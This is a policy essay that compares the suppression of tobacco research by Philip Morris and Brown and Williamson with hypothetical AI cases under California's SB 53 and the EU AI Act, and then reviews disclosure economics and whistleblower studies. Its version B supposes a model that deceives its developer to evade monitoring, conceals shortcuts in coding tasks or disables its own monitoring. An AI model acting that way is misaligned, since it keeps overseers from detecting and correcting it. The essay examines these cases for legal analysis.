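For years, Victor DeNoble of Philip Morris and Jeffrey Wigand of Brown and Williamson could not tell the public what they knew about cigarettes. An AI researcher who made a comparable discovery today might have rights that neither man had, depending on the kind of harm.

### Rats and levers at Philip Morris

In 1980 Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a chemical relative of nicotine that smokers would find just as rewarding but that would be less harmful to the heart. To judge a substitute, DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele needed to measure how rewarding nicotine was. DeNoble described the work in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, for the federal government's later lawsuit against the industry.

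DeNoble and Mele put a rat with a tube in its vein into a chamber with two levers. One lever did nothing, and the other started a pump that delivered nicotine. A drug that keeps an animal pressing is called a reinforcer, and being a reinforcer is one hallmark of a drug that people may abuse. Other laboratories had published at least three such studies, but they had used food as an inducement, which made it hard to tell whether the rats were pressing for nicotine. DeNoble and Mele managed without food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13. Their rats pressed for nicotine, kept pressing, and pressed more often when the dose was reduced.

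Tests with two blocking drugs then showed that the rats were pressing the lever for nicotine's effects on the brain. Rats that received mecamylamine, which blocks those effects, did not give themselves nicotine. Rats that received hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects elsewhere in the body, continued to do so.

The study did not prove that nicotine is addictive, and DeNoble testified that he had not designed it to test that. It used about 18 rats, which worked less hard for nicotine than rats do for cocaine. When he and Mele took nicotine away from rats that had been receiving it regularly, they saw no change in behaviour. Deseret News' *Firm Forced Withdrawal of '83 Study on Nicotine* reported that the researchers had concluded nicotine was addictive, which goes further than DeNoble did. A Philip Morris executive complained in 1994 that DeNoble had made his findings more dramatic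 over time. But according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), DeNoble told Congress that year that "you cannot prove addiction from a rat" and said only that more work was needed.

The company kept the work secret from the start. Staff brought the animals in at night or very early in the morning, and for two years DeNoble could not discuss his research even at internal meetings. Only directors and more senior managers could get his reports. The one result his managers encouraged him to publish was the absence of withdrawal symptoms, which an internal memo called "most important for PM and the industry".

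In late 1982 DeNoble presented the research at headquarters in New York. Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". The company still let DeNoble submit the paper to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it for September 1983. In July his managers told him to withdraw it. That November Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble remembers as the company's president, watched the rats at work and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive, but a company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

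On 5 April 1984 Philip Morris closed the laboratory and ordered DeNoble to kill the animals. The company told him the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. He could take a much lower job, accept a settlement, or stay on the payroll while he looked for work elsewhere. When he returned a week later to open a safe, the cages, equipment and data were gone.

His confidentiality agreement lasted for life. In 1985 the company refused him permission to publish, but in 1986 he and Mele submitted two papers and spoke at two conferences. A company lawyer threatened action. One paper, on where nicotine acts in the brain, had already gone to press, but they withdrew the other, the rat study, for a second time.

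The public learned of the study in March 1994, more than ten years after the first withdrawal, when David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), disclosed it at a congressional hearing (Los Angeles Times, 1994). DeNoble and Mele testified a month later. SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble*, which draws on his own biographical note, says Congress released him from the agreement.

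### Brown and Williamson's head of research

Wigand, a biochemist, joined Brown and Williamson in 1989 to work on a safer cigarette, according to Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand*. He soon ran a department of 243 people and earned $300,000 a year. Yet he saw little of the research, as Brenner (1996) recounts in *The Man Who Knew Too Much*. The company's British parent did its nicotine research overseas, and Wigand says he learned of important health studies only after he had left, from papers a paralegal had taken from a Louisville law firm.

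Wigand also says that after the group's scientists met in Vancouver, a company lawyer asked him to approve a three-page version of about 15 pages of minutes. The lawyer testified that the chief executive had assigned the revision to Wigand.

In 1992 Wigand read a government report that coumarin, an additive in the company's pipe tobacco, caused tumours in rats and mice. He wanted to remove it, but by his account Thomas Sandefur, the company's president, said this would hurt sales. Sandefur became chief executive in January 1993, and the company dismissed Wigand on 24 March.

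Brown and Williamson then sued him for telling a colleague about his severance terms, and tried to take away his medical benefits. One of his daughters had spina bifida. He settled by signing a lifelong agreement that he could have breached by saying anything about the company. In April 1994 he watched Sandefur tell Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive, and began secretly helping the FDA.

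In 1995 Wigand recorded an interview for *60 Minutes*, a CBS news programme. The network's general counsel warned that Brown and Williamson could sue CBS for "tortious interference", which means persuading someone to break a contract. Brenner dates the warning to September, while the American Journalism Review says the order to drop the story came in early November. By then thousands of Brown and Williamson's papers had been on the internet for months, and they supported much of what Wigand said.

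Although CBS had held back the interview, the company sued Wigand for theft, fraud and breach of contract on 21 November, and a Kentucky judge ordered him not to testify in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). He gave his deposition anyway. In January 1996 *The Wall Street Journal* published a leaked copy, in which he said that Sandefur had lied to Congress and that lawyers had hidden damaging research. Company lawyers denied that Sandefur had lied. CBS broadcast the interview in early February, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Quashing 60 Minutes tobacco subpoenas upheld*. Wigand remained under threat of lawsuits until the industry's deal with the states in June 1997.

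### The same discoveries at an AI company

Suppose a Californian developer has more than $500 million in revenue, sells its model in Europe and has signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. In version A, a researcher at the company finds that its chatbot makes many users dependent on it. In version B, she finds that a model deceives the company to evade monitoring. In both versions, her managers stop her from publishing, force her out and hold her to a confidentiality agreement.

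The table gives the most likely legal answers and the clauses they depend on. The answers cover what the rules require, but a company might disclose more or break the law. Sections numbered 22757 and 1107 are from SB 53 as the California Legislature passed it.

| Question | A: users become dependent | B: the model deceives its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company do the study? (SB 53) | No: not a catastrophic risk (§ 22757.11(c)) | **Uncertain:** only if its own framework commits it to (§ 22757.12(a)) |
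| Must the company do the study? (EU) | **Uncertain:** only if dependence is a systemic risk (AI Act, Arts. 3(65), 55(1)) | Yes (AI Act, Art. 55(1); Code, Appendix 1.4) |
| Must it tell officials? (SB 53) | No (§§ 22757.11(d), 22757.12(d)) | **Uncertain:** within 15 days if the deception counts as an incident (§§ 22757.11(d)(4), 22757.13(c)); a periodic summary if the company assessed risk from internal use (§ 22757.12(d)) |
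| Must it tell officials? (EU) | **Uncertain:** same test as for doing the study (Code, Commitment 7) | Yes, normally by the model's European release (Code, Commitment 7) |
| Must it publish? (SB 53) | No (§ 22757.12(c)(2)) | A summary on release, if the study was part of a framework assessment (§ 22757.12(c)(2)) |
| Must it publish? (EU) | **Uncertain:** probably not (Code, Measure 10.2) | **Uncertain:** a summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk (Code, Measure 10.2) |
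| Is she protected if she tells California's Attorney General? | Only if she reasonably believes the company broke a law (Labor Code § 1102.5(b)) | Yes, if she is a covered employee and reasonably believes the danger is catastrophic; **uncertain** who is covered (§§ 1107(b), 1107.1(a)) |
| Is she protected if she tells the EU's AI Office? | **Uncertain:** requires a suspected breach of the AI Act (Art. 87; Directive 2019/1937) | Yes for a suspected breach, if she works in Europe; **uncertain** if she works in California (same clauses) |
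| Is she protected if she tells a journalist? | Not under these California laws (§§ 1102.5(b), 1107.1(a)); **uncertain** in Europe (Directive, Art. 15) | Not under these California laws (same clauses); in Europe, if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent (Directive, Art. 15) |
| Would a government tester find it? | Unlikely; the American and British agreements are voluntary, though the EU can order a test (AI Act, Art. 92) | Possibly; same position |

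### Why dependence is mostly outside the rules

SB 53 excludes version A for two reasons. Dependence develops in one user at a time, so the harm does not come from a single incident. The harm also does not involve weapons, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or a model escaping control, which are the only routes to harm that the act counts. Nearly every important duty in the act, including the ban on false statements, depends on the act's definition of harm. If an executive who had the study told Congress that the chatbot is not habit-forming, SB 53 would not apply, though laws on perjury or consumer deception might.

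Europe's rules may cover this case. Systemic risk under the AI Act includes slow damage to public health, which a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could clearly cause. But the Act's definition also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The company's lawyers could argue that dependence comes from product design, such as a flattering tone or reminders to return, and that much weaker models cause it too.

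The Code does not settle the argument. It requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that people cannot stop using does not clearly count as harmful manipulation under the Code. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but the company makes the first judgement about which risks qualify.

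The better reading is that widespread dependence with measurable damage to health is a systemic risk, at least where the model's advanced abilities help cause it. If the study shows only that people use the chatbot heavily and are unhappy without it, the case for a systemic risk is much weaker. DeNoble's evidence was limited in a similar way, because he could show that rats would work to get nicotine but not that people were addicted to it. A company that wants to keep a finding off its list can always point to whatever remains unproved.

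Even on the more favorable reading, the AI Office would receive the finding but the public might not. That would still improve on 1983, when Philip Morris did not have to report its finding to any regulator.

A government tester is unlikely to provide the missing evidence, because dependence develops over months of use, far longer than a typical test before release, and the company has the usage records. The European Commission could demand the study if an official suspected it existed.

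### Why deception is covered, with gaps

Version B fits SB 53 much better. The company must describe in its framework how it manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, so it can hardly ignore the subject. Who hears about the researcher's discovery then depends on how she made it.

If an AI researcher ran a test designed to provoke deception, the result is not a critical safety incident. The company should still summarize the result when it releases the model, provided the test was part of an assessment under the framework. If she was reviewing records of the model's ordinary work and noticed that it had been hiding things, the exclusion for tests does not apply, and the company may have to notify California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. DeNoble was developing a method when he found that rats would work for nicotine without food.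 An AI researcher who also found deception by accident, while improving a monitoring tool, would have a stronger case for an incident report than a colleague who had gone looking for it.

The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company is the first to judge whether it does. A model that conceals a shortcut in a coding task probably doesn't meet this test, but one that disables its own monitoring while working on the company's security systems might.

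European law has the stronger requirement to report the study. Signatories must assess four risks, including loss of control, and send the results to the AI Office in the Model Report. But California's rule is stricter about the deception itself. The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, so deception that hurts nobody does not trigger the EU's incident deadlines.

The researcher is probably a covered employee, since LawAI thinks the definition is broad enough to include most staff whose work relates to AI safety. She can call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 opens to reports of catastrophic danger. If the company misses the 15-day deadline, any employee can report that as a violation.

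She may be protected even if she never contacts the state. SB 53 covers warnings to a manager, and DeNoble briefed his managers every week. Section 1102.5 expressly includes reports that are part of an employee's job, but section 1107.1 is unclear on whether they count. If her briefings count and helped cause her removal, the company would have to prove it would have removed her anyway for independent reasons. Philip Morris's explanation would fail that test, since the rats' behavior was what made the work conflict with the industry's position in court.

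The company could still end the research. SB 53 has no clause that makes a developer finish a study or keep the raw data.

Its anonymous reporting channel would not have given Philip Morris's leaders any new information either, since Pollack had stood in the laboratory and watched. But the company would have had to share reports made through the channel with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, and telling a scientist not to answer a question would not have removed that duty.

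A government tester might find the same deception, but that depends on whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. METR learned from OpenAI itself about one model's attempts at concealment.

### Lifelong agreements and the press

Both tobacco companies relied on contracts that still bound employees after they left. SB 53 bans contracts that block protected reports, so the researcher's agreement in version B could not lawfully stop her from going to the Attorney General while she worked there. Her position after she leaves is less clear, because the act's definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees. A court might well hold that an agreement she signed on her first day remains unenforceable after she leaves. But Wigand signed his harshest agreement months after his dismissal, to settle a lawsuit, and a similar agreement today would be harder to bring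 under the ban. Europe's whistleblower directive avoids this problem by explicitly protecting former employees.

In version A, the agreement would restrict her almost as much as DeNoble's restricted him. When FDA investigators contacted him in February 1994, he told them about his secrecy agreement. SB 53 would not have changed his answer, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover nicotine addiction.

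CBS's lawyers could give the same advice today about either version. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, so a contract that forbids them can remain valid, and a broadcaster that persuades a researcher to break it risks a lawsuit. In Europe, the researcher could go to the press about version B if the authorities had her report and took no appropriate action within the time limit. The company could not then easily use a contract to suppress the interview.

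Wigand's most influential disclosure would also have fallen partly outside California's protection. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls his deposition for the states the most important evidence from inside the industry. He gave it in a case brought by Mississippi's attorney general, who is neither California's Attorney General nor a federal authority. An AI researcher who reported a danger that broke no law to another state's attorney general would have no clear protection under section 1107.1, even in version B.

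## What economic theory and older disclosure laws show

Making companies report their hazard research can discourage them from doing it, because the surest way to have nothing to report is to do no research. Philip Morris, for example, would have had no rat study to suppress if it had never built DeNoble's laboratory. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s. They started from the surprisingly encouraging result that buyers can get the truth out of a seller who has no duty to disclose it.

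### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that it holds between zero and 100. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but he may keep quiet. If he does, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would do better to say there are at least three. If he says there are at least six, buyers can conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could charge more by saying so.

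The seller therefore does best to tell the whole truth, even when it is unflattering. Grossman made the temptation to hide it as strong as he could, by giving the seller a monopoly and customers who would never buy from him again, and the result still held. So once a law punishes lying, also requiring sellers to disclose what they know adds nothing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same thing for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. Call the product's quality θ, the salesman's data x, and his report r(x). He can always show everything, so he never settles for a report that makes the product look worse than the data do:

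E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x

Buyers who understand how salesmen behave can't be too optimistic on average, so both sides of this inequality have the same average, the product's expected quality. Since one side is never below the other, the two must be equal in every case, which means that no salesman fools anyone.

By this logic, smokers in the 1960s should have taken the companies' silence about their animal studies as proof that the results were bad. Most didn't, so some of the assumptions must fail in practice.

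One of Grossman's assumptions is that buyers can easily check a claim after the sale. He gives the weight of a diamond as a claim that buyers can check, and a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world as one that a patient could hardly check without going to medical school. An AI developer's statement that its safeguards are adequate is much more like the doctor's boast. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but this gives buyers little help with claims that nobody can test.

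Another assumption is that buyers can take in everything the seller might tell them. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman reports his most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Readers of a long system card could reason the same way, but they don't know how many tests the company ran, whereas Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts the salesman has.

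People also have to be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple game in which one player held private information and could choose whether to reveal it. These players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Smokers waited decades for that feedback, and the public can't learn about catastrophic risks by living through repeated catastrophes.

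### When nobody knows whether the company looked

The apple example also depends on buyers knowing that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In his best-known model, the manager may have no news. Shareholders can't tell whether a silent manager has no news or is withholding it, so they can't assume that every silent manager is hiding the worst.

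Milgrom had noticed this gap in his proof, which assumes that a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that a better model would treat the amount of data the salesman has as uncertain, but he left that work to others.

Some made-up numbers show how much cover this gives a company. Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a product they knew to be safe and 40 for one they knew to be hazardous, and that 70% of products are safe. A product about which nobody knows anything is then worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. Let u be the share of companies that have no test result. The silent companies are all of these, plus the companies that tested and found a hazard, so buyers who reason correctly will pay a silent company

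[82u + 40 × 0.3(1 − u)] / [u + 0.3(1 − u)]

| Share of companies with no result | What buyers pay a silent company |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 10% | 51 |
| 50% | 72 |
| 90% | 81 |

If every company has tested its product, a company earns no more by staying silent about a hazard than by disclosing it. If half have not tested, a company that knows its product is hazardous gains 32 by staying silent, and the companies that never tested lose 10 because buyers suspect them of hiding a hazard. This happens even when buyers make the best judgment they can with the information they have.

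AI developers can also have good reasons not to disclose information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that companies reveal whether and how they have stress-tested the safeguards on models they use internally, partly so that outside experts could spot weaknesses. It also warns that such details could expose vulnerabilities to attackers, and that companies may be reluctant to disclose results that point to weak safeguards. When a company discloses nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it is concerned about attackers or reluctant to reveal poor results.

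### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

So far, the companies have received their results for free. Now suppose any company can test its product at a cost of 5. We can then compare two rules.

Under the first rule, disclosure is voluntary. If buyers expect every company to test, they assume a silent company's product is hazardous and pay 40 for it. A company that tests has a 70% chance of proving its product safe and charging 100. The expected gain from testing is therefore 0.7 × 60 − 5 = 37, so every company tests. Companies with safe products announce their results, and buyers correctly infer that the other products are hazardous.

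The companies would not all stay ignorant. If buyers believed that nobody tested, they would pay 82 for a silent company's product. One company could then test in secret, announce a good result and sell for 100, or hide a bad result and still get 82. Its expected gain, after the cost of the test, would be 0.7 × 18 − 5 = 7.6, so some company would do it, and buyers would stop assuming that silent companies hadn't tested.

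The second rule requires companies to disclose any test result but lets them choose whether to test. If companies obey, buyers know that a silent company hasn't tested and pay it 82. A company that tests also expects 82 on average, but the test costs 5, which leaves 77. So no company tests, and there are no results to disclose.

Companies would prefer the mandatory rule. Each earns 82 under it and 77 under voluntary disclosure, because under voluntary disclosure they have to test just to avoid buyers' suspicion.

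*Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) models a related problem, in which a sender decides how much evidence to gather and whether to pay an outside firm to certify it. She would like to promise not to gather any, but she can't make that promise credible if the receiver can't see whether she has. When evidence is cheap enough, she gathers it secretly, which benefits the receiver. The receiver is never better off when the gathering is visible than when it is hidden. This suggests that the public doesn't always gain from seeing which tests a company runs, because a company that can prove it ran none has an innocent explanation for its silence.

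### How far the result goes

The numbers above are an extreme case. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, used a fuller model and found that a duty to disclose reduces the value of testing but does not eliminate it.

In their model, each company makes a different product, which does an expected amount of harm h. A company can learn h by paying k, and k varies from company to company. Companies aren't liable for the harm, and consumers buy less of a product the more harm they expect. If π(h) is the profit from a product that consumers know does harm h, then under mandatory disclosure the information is worth

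E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the company. This is positive because a company that knows its risk can choose a better price for its product. In the example above it was zero, because each company sold the same amount whatever buyers learned, and the average price with a test was the same as the price without one.

Under voluntary disclosure, let H be the harm that consumers expect from a company that says nothing. A company reveals its result only if h is below H, so the information is worth

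∫₀ᴴ [π(h) − π(H)] f(h) dh

where f(h) gives the likelihood of each level of harm. Polinsky and Shavell show that this is always the larger of the two amounts. A company that tests can bury bad news, and one that doesn't test earns less than it would under a mandatory rule, because consumers suspect it.

H depends in turn on who is silent:

H = qE[h] + (1 − q)E[h | h ≥ H]

Here q is the probability that a silent company hasn't tested. Companies for which testing is expensive don't test, so those that have found a hazard can stay silent and be mistaken for them. This is Dye's problem again, except that companies now choose whether to test.

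Polinsky and Shavell conclude that society could be better off under either mandatory or voluntary disclosure, and they found no simple condition for telling which. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers all the results that exist. Under voluntary disclosure, companies do more studies but release only the good results. The extra studies show that some products are safer than people feared, and more people then buy them. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't address tobacco-style concealment, because companies would not release the extra studies that found a hazard.

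Companies may test too little under either rule. If demand is linear, information under mandatory disclosure is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society, because the company captures only part of what its customers gain. In that case, both values also rise in proportion to the variance of h as long as the product stays on sale, so research is worth most when the product's danger is most uncertain.

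Several of the assumptions matter a good deal for AI.

The companies in the model can't use what they learn to make a safer product, because they choose their precautions before they test. If a company in the simple example could instead remove a hazard for 20, it would expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 − 5 = 89 from testing. That is more than the 82 it would expect without testing, so it would test even though it had to publish. An AI developer can often retrain a model or add safeguards before release, so it has more reason to look for hazards than the cigarette companies had after they failed to make a safe cigarette. A developer that doubts it can fix what it finds is in the same position as those companies.

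The models also assume that the harm falls on customers. If it falls on strangers, customers may pay 100 for the hazardous product as well as the safe one, and a test then earns the company nothing under either rule. Most victims of a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help would never have used the chatbot. Market pressure should work better for harms to users, such as dependence, which SB 53 leaves out. Others, including regulators, investors and developers' own staff, may care about strangers, but the models don't describe how they react when a developer stays silent.

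Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a company has a result, because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify. In the simple example, a company gains 42 by hiding a hazard while buyers pay silent companies 82, so only an expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught) above 42 would make it disclose the hazard. But an expected penalty of just over 25 is enough to stop companies from testing, because testing then yields 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (82 − 25.3) − 5, or about the 82 they would get without testing. Below 25, companies test and hide the bad results, at least until buyers grow suspicious.

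SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is probably at the low end of this range for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The act is therefore unlikely to deter developers from doing research, but the fine alone is also unlikely to make them disclose a result that would make them lose a major product. Lawsuits and bad publicity could make concealment considerably more expensive.

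### Would liability solve the problem?

Polinsky and Shavell also examined how making companies liable for the harm they cause affects disclosure. The effect depends on the kind of liability. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. Companies in the model take enough care to avoid paying, so consumers still bear the harm and the results for disclosure are the same as without liability.

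Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers who expect full compensation don't care whether a product is hazardous, so disclosure doesn't matter to them. The company still has some reason to test, because it can build the cost of the harm into its price. If consumers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug with meals, and lose compensation if they don't, the company gains by disclosing a hazard, because careful customers cost it less.

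This answer is more attractive for bicycles than for AI because it requires full compensation, and a developer whose model helped to kill thousands of people might not have enough money to pay it. The negligence result is also too simple. It assumes that courts set a standard of care that doesn't depend on what the company's own researchers found. In practice, plaintiffs use a company's research against it, and Philip Morris cited litigation when it closed DeNoble's laboratory. Liability, like a disclosure rule, can make research riskier for a company to have.

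### Who chooses the tests under the AI rules

If a duty to disclose discourages companies from testing, the obvious remedy is to require testing too. Polinsky and Shavell say that if the government could perfectly regulate how companies gather information, it should make them disclose everything they find. A company in the example would then make 77 and couldn't avoid the cost of 5 by staying ignorant.

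SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their own tests. A large developer must run any test it promises in its framework, but it can leave out a test whose result it fears. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended publication requirements informed by clear standards from policymakers, but California enacted the requirements without the standards.

This is uncomfortably close to the second rule in the example, which requires disclosure but not testing. Making the frameworks public helps somewhat, because Grossman's buyers would treat a test missing from one company's framework as a bad sign, especially if its rivals all promised to run it. But by the reasoning in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, openly leaving a test out of the framework could also protect the company, because nobody would then interpret its silence on the subject as concealment.

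Europe comes much closer than California to requiring developers to test. A signatory to the Code of Practice must always assess four risks, including loss of control, so it can't choose to stay ignorant about them. For other risks, its obligations are roughly the same as a developer's in California.

A required test can also be weak. The economic models assume that a company that pays for a test learns the truth. But an evaluator who stops after an afternoon of prompting may report that an AI model can't do something it can, and the company would have met its duty to test without learning much. A regulator therefore has to judge how thoroughly the company tested, which is harder than checking that it submitted a report.

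### Older laws that require the test

American product safety law already requires some testing, but the requirements tend to be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell describe two. Bicycle manufacturers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress manufacturers must test whether a mattress resists a flame of a certain intensity for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they don't have to find out whether the smoke is poisonous.

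Polinsky and Shavell blame regulators' limited knowledge. Regulators can require only the tests that somebody has thought of, and the company usually knows better where its product is likely to fail. The Code's list of four compulsory risks has the same weakness, and it goes out of date faster than the official list for bicycles because new AI models can have abilities that earlier ones lacked.

Drug law is stricter than most of SB 53's incident reporting because its duty to report applies even if nobody has been hurt. The Food and Drug Administration requires written safety reports during investigations of new drugs, and these must include any laboratory animal finding that "suggests a significant risk for human subjects". If cigarettes had been an experimental drug, Philip Morris would have struggled to justify confining its sidestream smoke results to a letter to its chief scientist.

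Drug companies do animal studies even though they must report the results, because they need evidence of safety to get a new drug approved. In the example, this would mean that an untested product earns nothing, so a company would pay 5 for a chance to sell. Pesticide makers must also supply toxicity studies. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model, so an untested model can earn as much as a tested one unless customers object.

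Requiring approval has drawbacks that the disclosure models leave out, especially the delay to products that turn out to be safe. It also depends on officials who know what a convincing safety study looks like. Toxicologists have had generations to work this out for chemicals, but AI evaluators still disagree about it.

### Older laws that require only the report

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which exempts tobacco, requires companies to report findings of substantial risk to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company makes the first judgement about whether a finding qualifies, and a company that ran no study has nothing to report.

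Chemical companies have not always reported hazard research when the law required it. When the EPA encouraged them to audit their own files, they turned in old studies that they should have reported earlier. DuPont also paid to settle EPA claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon. The EPA had to look for this research or give companies a reason to disclose it, because the legal duty alone was not enough.

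The same episodes count against the most pessimistic version of the theory, in which a duty to disclose stops companies from testing. Companies that had stopped testing would have had no overdue studies to hand in. Those that did hand in studies may have kept testing to protect their workers, satisfy other regulators or improve their products, and AI developers have similar reasons to test. But an audit can't count the studies that managers cancelled because they feared having to disclose the results, and Polinsky and Shavell's argument is about those studies.

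The rules for clinical trials deal more directly with Dye's problem. Sponsors of many trials have to enter them in a public register and later post the results. Once a trial is on the register, outsiders know that the sponsor looked, and they can see when the results are overdue. Many sponsors have posted results late or not at all, but outsiders can count the missing results without access to a company's files. Nobody could do that for the animal studies at Philip Morris.

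SB 53 has no comparable register of planned evaluations, so the public usually hears about a particular test only if the company reports its result. A register would be harder to run for AI than for medicine. A clinical trial takes months or years and involves doctors and patients outside the company, so it is hard to hide. An engineer working alone can test a model in a few hours, and it isn't obvious when such a test becomes a study that the company should register.

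Cigarette makers now have a reporting duty too. The 2009 law that put them under the Food and Drug Administration requires them to give the agency documents about the health effects of their products. This duty is the closest equivalent to the rule that tobacco companies avoided in the 1970s, and it would have covered much of what they learned from experiments on rats and mice. But the law came after lawsuits had put the industry's old memos on the internet, and companies that have been through that have strong reason to be careful about what they study and write down. An official who receives few documents can't tell from them alone whether a company is hiding its research or has stopped doing it.

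## What studies of whistleblowers have measured

When a company hands over few documents, its employees can tell a regulator whether it has stopped studying hazards or is hiding the results. Researchers have measured how often employees volunteer such information and what happens to them afterwards, but nearly all the evidence concerns fraud.

A law can encourage whistleblowers by forbidding employers to retaliate, by sending reports to somebody who has to act on them, or by paying for reports. People often call all three "whistleblower protection", but a law can do one without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

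### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known count, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), identified who brought to light every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of the frauds, more than any other group. Industry regulators revealed 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, only 6%.

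Most employees who knew something kept quiet. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a consulting firm, points out that with frauds this large, several people at each company must have known at least part of what was going on. They had reason to be careful, because 82% of named whistleblowers said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties, according to the magazine CFO. That figure is self-reported and leaves out anonymous whistleblowers, who would have been harder to punish.

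The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, gave new protection to employees who report fraud. The share of detected frauds that employees revealed then fell from 21% to 16%. Zingales blamed most of the fall on how little employees gain by speaking up. But auditors and others with an explicit duty to look for fraud also got better at finding it, and their share rose from 35% to slightly more than half, which would have reduced the employees' share even if just as many employees had come forward.

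A more basic problem with every study of this kind is that researchers can count only the wrongdoing that somebody exposed. Suppose companies commit 300 frauds a year and a third are exposed. A new law then reduces the number of frauds to 200 and raises the share exposed to half. Researchers would count 100 frauds a year both before and after the law, and might conclude that it had done nothing, when it had prevented 100 frauds a year.

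### How often employees won

Sarbanes-Oxley is a good test of legal protection because its wording was so favourable to whistleblowers. It put the same heavy burden of proof on employers as California's SB 53 does. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, called Sarbanes-Oxley "the promised land" when it was new.

*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) studied decisions on whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Earlier research on employment cases had relied mostly on published court opinions, which are an unrepresentative fraction of the disputes. Moberly instead obtained every decision from the law's first three years, more than 700, and coded the reasons given in each.

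Whistleblower complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) went first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it resolved (3.6%). Administrative law judges found for the employee in six of the 93 appeals they heard (6.5%). The next step was a review board, which had never ruled for a whistleblower and had overturned three of those six wins, according to Accounting Today's *SOX whistleblowers open to retaliation*. The success rate had not improved by June 2010, when the department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066 (Center for Public Integrity, 2010).

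Most employees lost before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. About two-thirds of OSHA's rejections and 95% of judges' rejections were for legal or procedural defects. A third of the employees whose cases were rejected by judges had missed a 90-day deadline. Others worked for a private contractor or subsidiary of a listed company, had reported fraud in general instead of fraud against shareholders, or had not been specific enough.

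The generous burden of proof helped only employees who got past these obstacles, and it helped them unevenly. When judges considered whether the report had caused the punishment, employees won 55.6% of the time, though that rate is based on roughly ten cases. At OSHA, they won 10.7% of the time. Moberly thinks OSHA misapplied the test, partly because of its own regulations and a tight budget.

Congress has since doubled the deadline, and the Supreme Court has extended the protection to contractors' employees. The low win rate may also make the law look less effective than it was. Companies have the most reason to settle with employees who have strong cases, and Moberly could not observe disputes that ended before anyone filed a complaint, or employees who kept their jobs because a company feared legal action. Corporate defence lawyers attribute the low win rate to weak complaints.

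Even so, complaints under SB 53 could fail for the same reasons as those under Sarbanes-Oxley. The act copies the burden of proof that favours employees, but it also relies on terms like "covered employee" and "catastrophic risk", which are similar to those on which Sarbanes-Oxley complaints failed. SB 53 does at least let employees go straight to court. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make them start at the Department of Labor, as Sarbanes-Oxley does. One of Moberly's proposed remedies was to let employees skip the department.

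### Paying for information

The evidence for rewards is better, mainly because courts have changed the size of rewards in ways that researchers could use. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, often 15 to 25%. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case.

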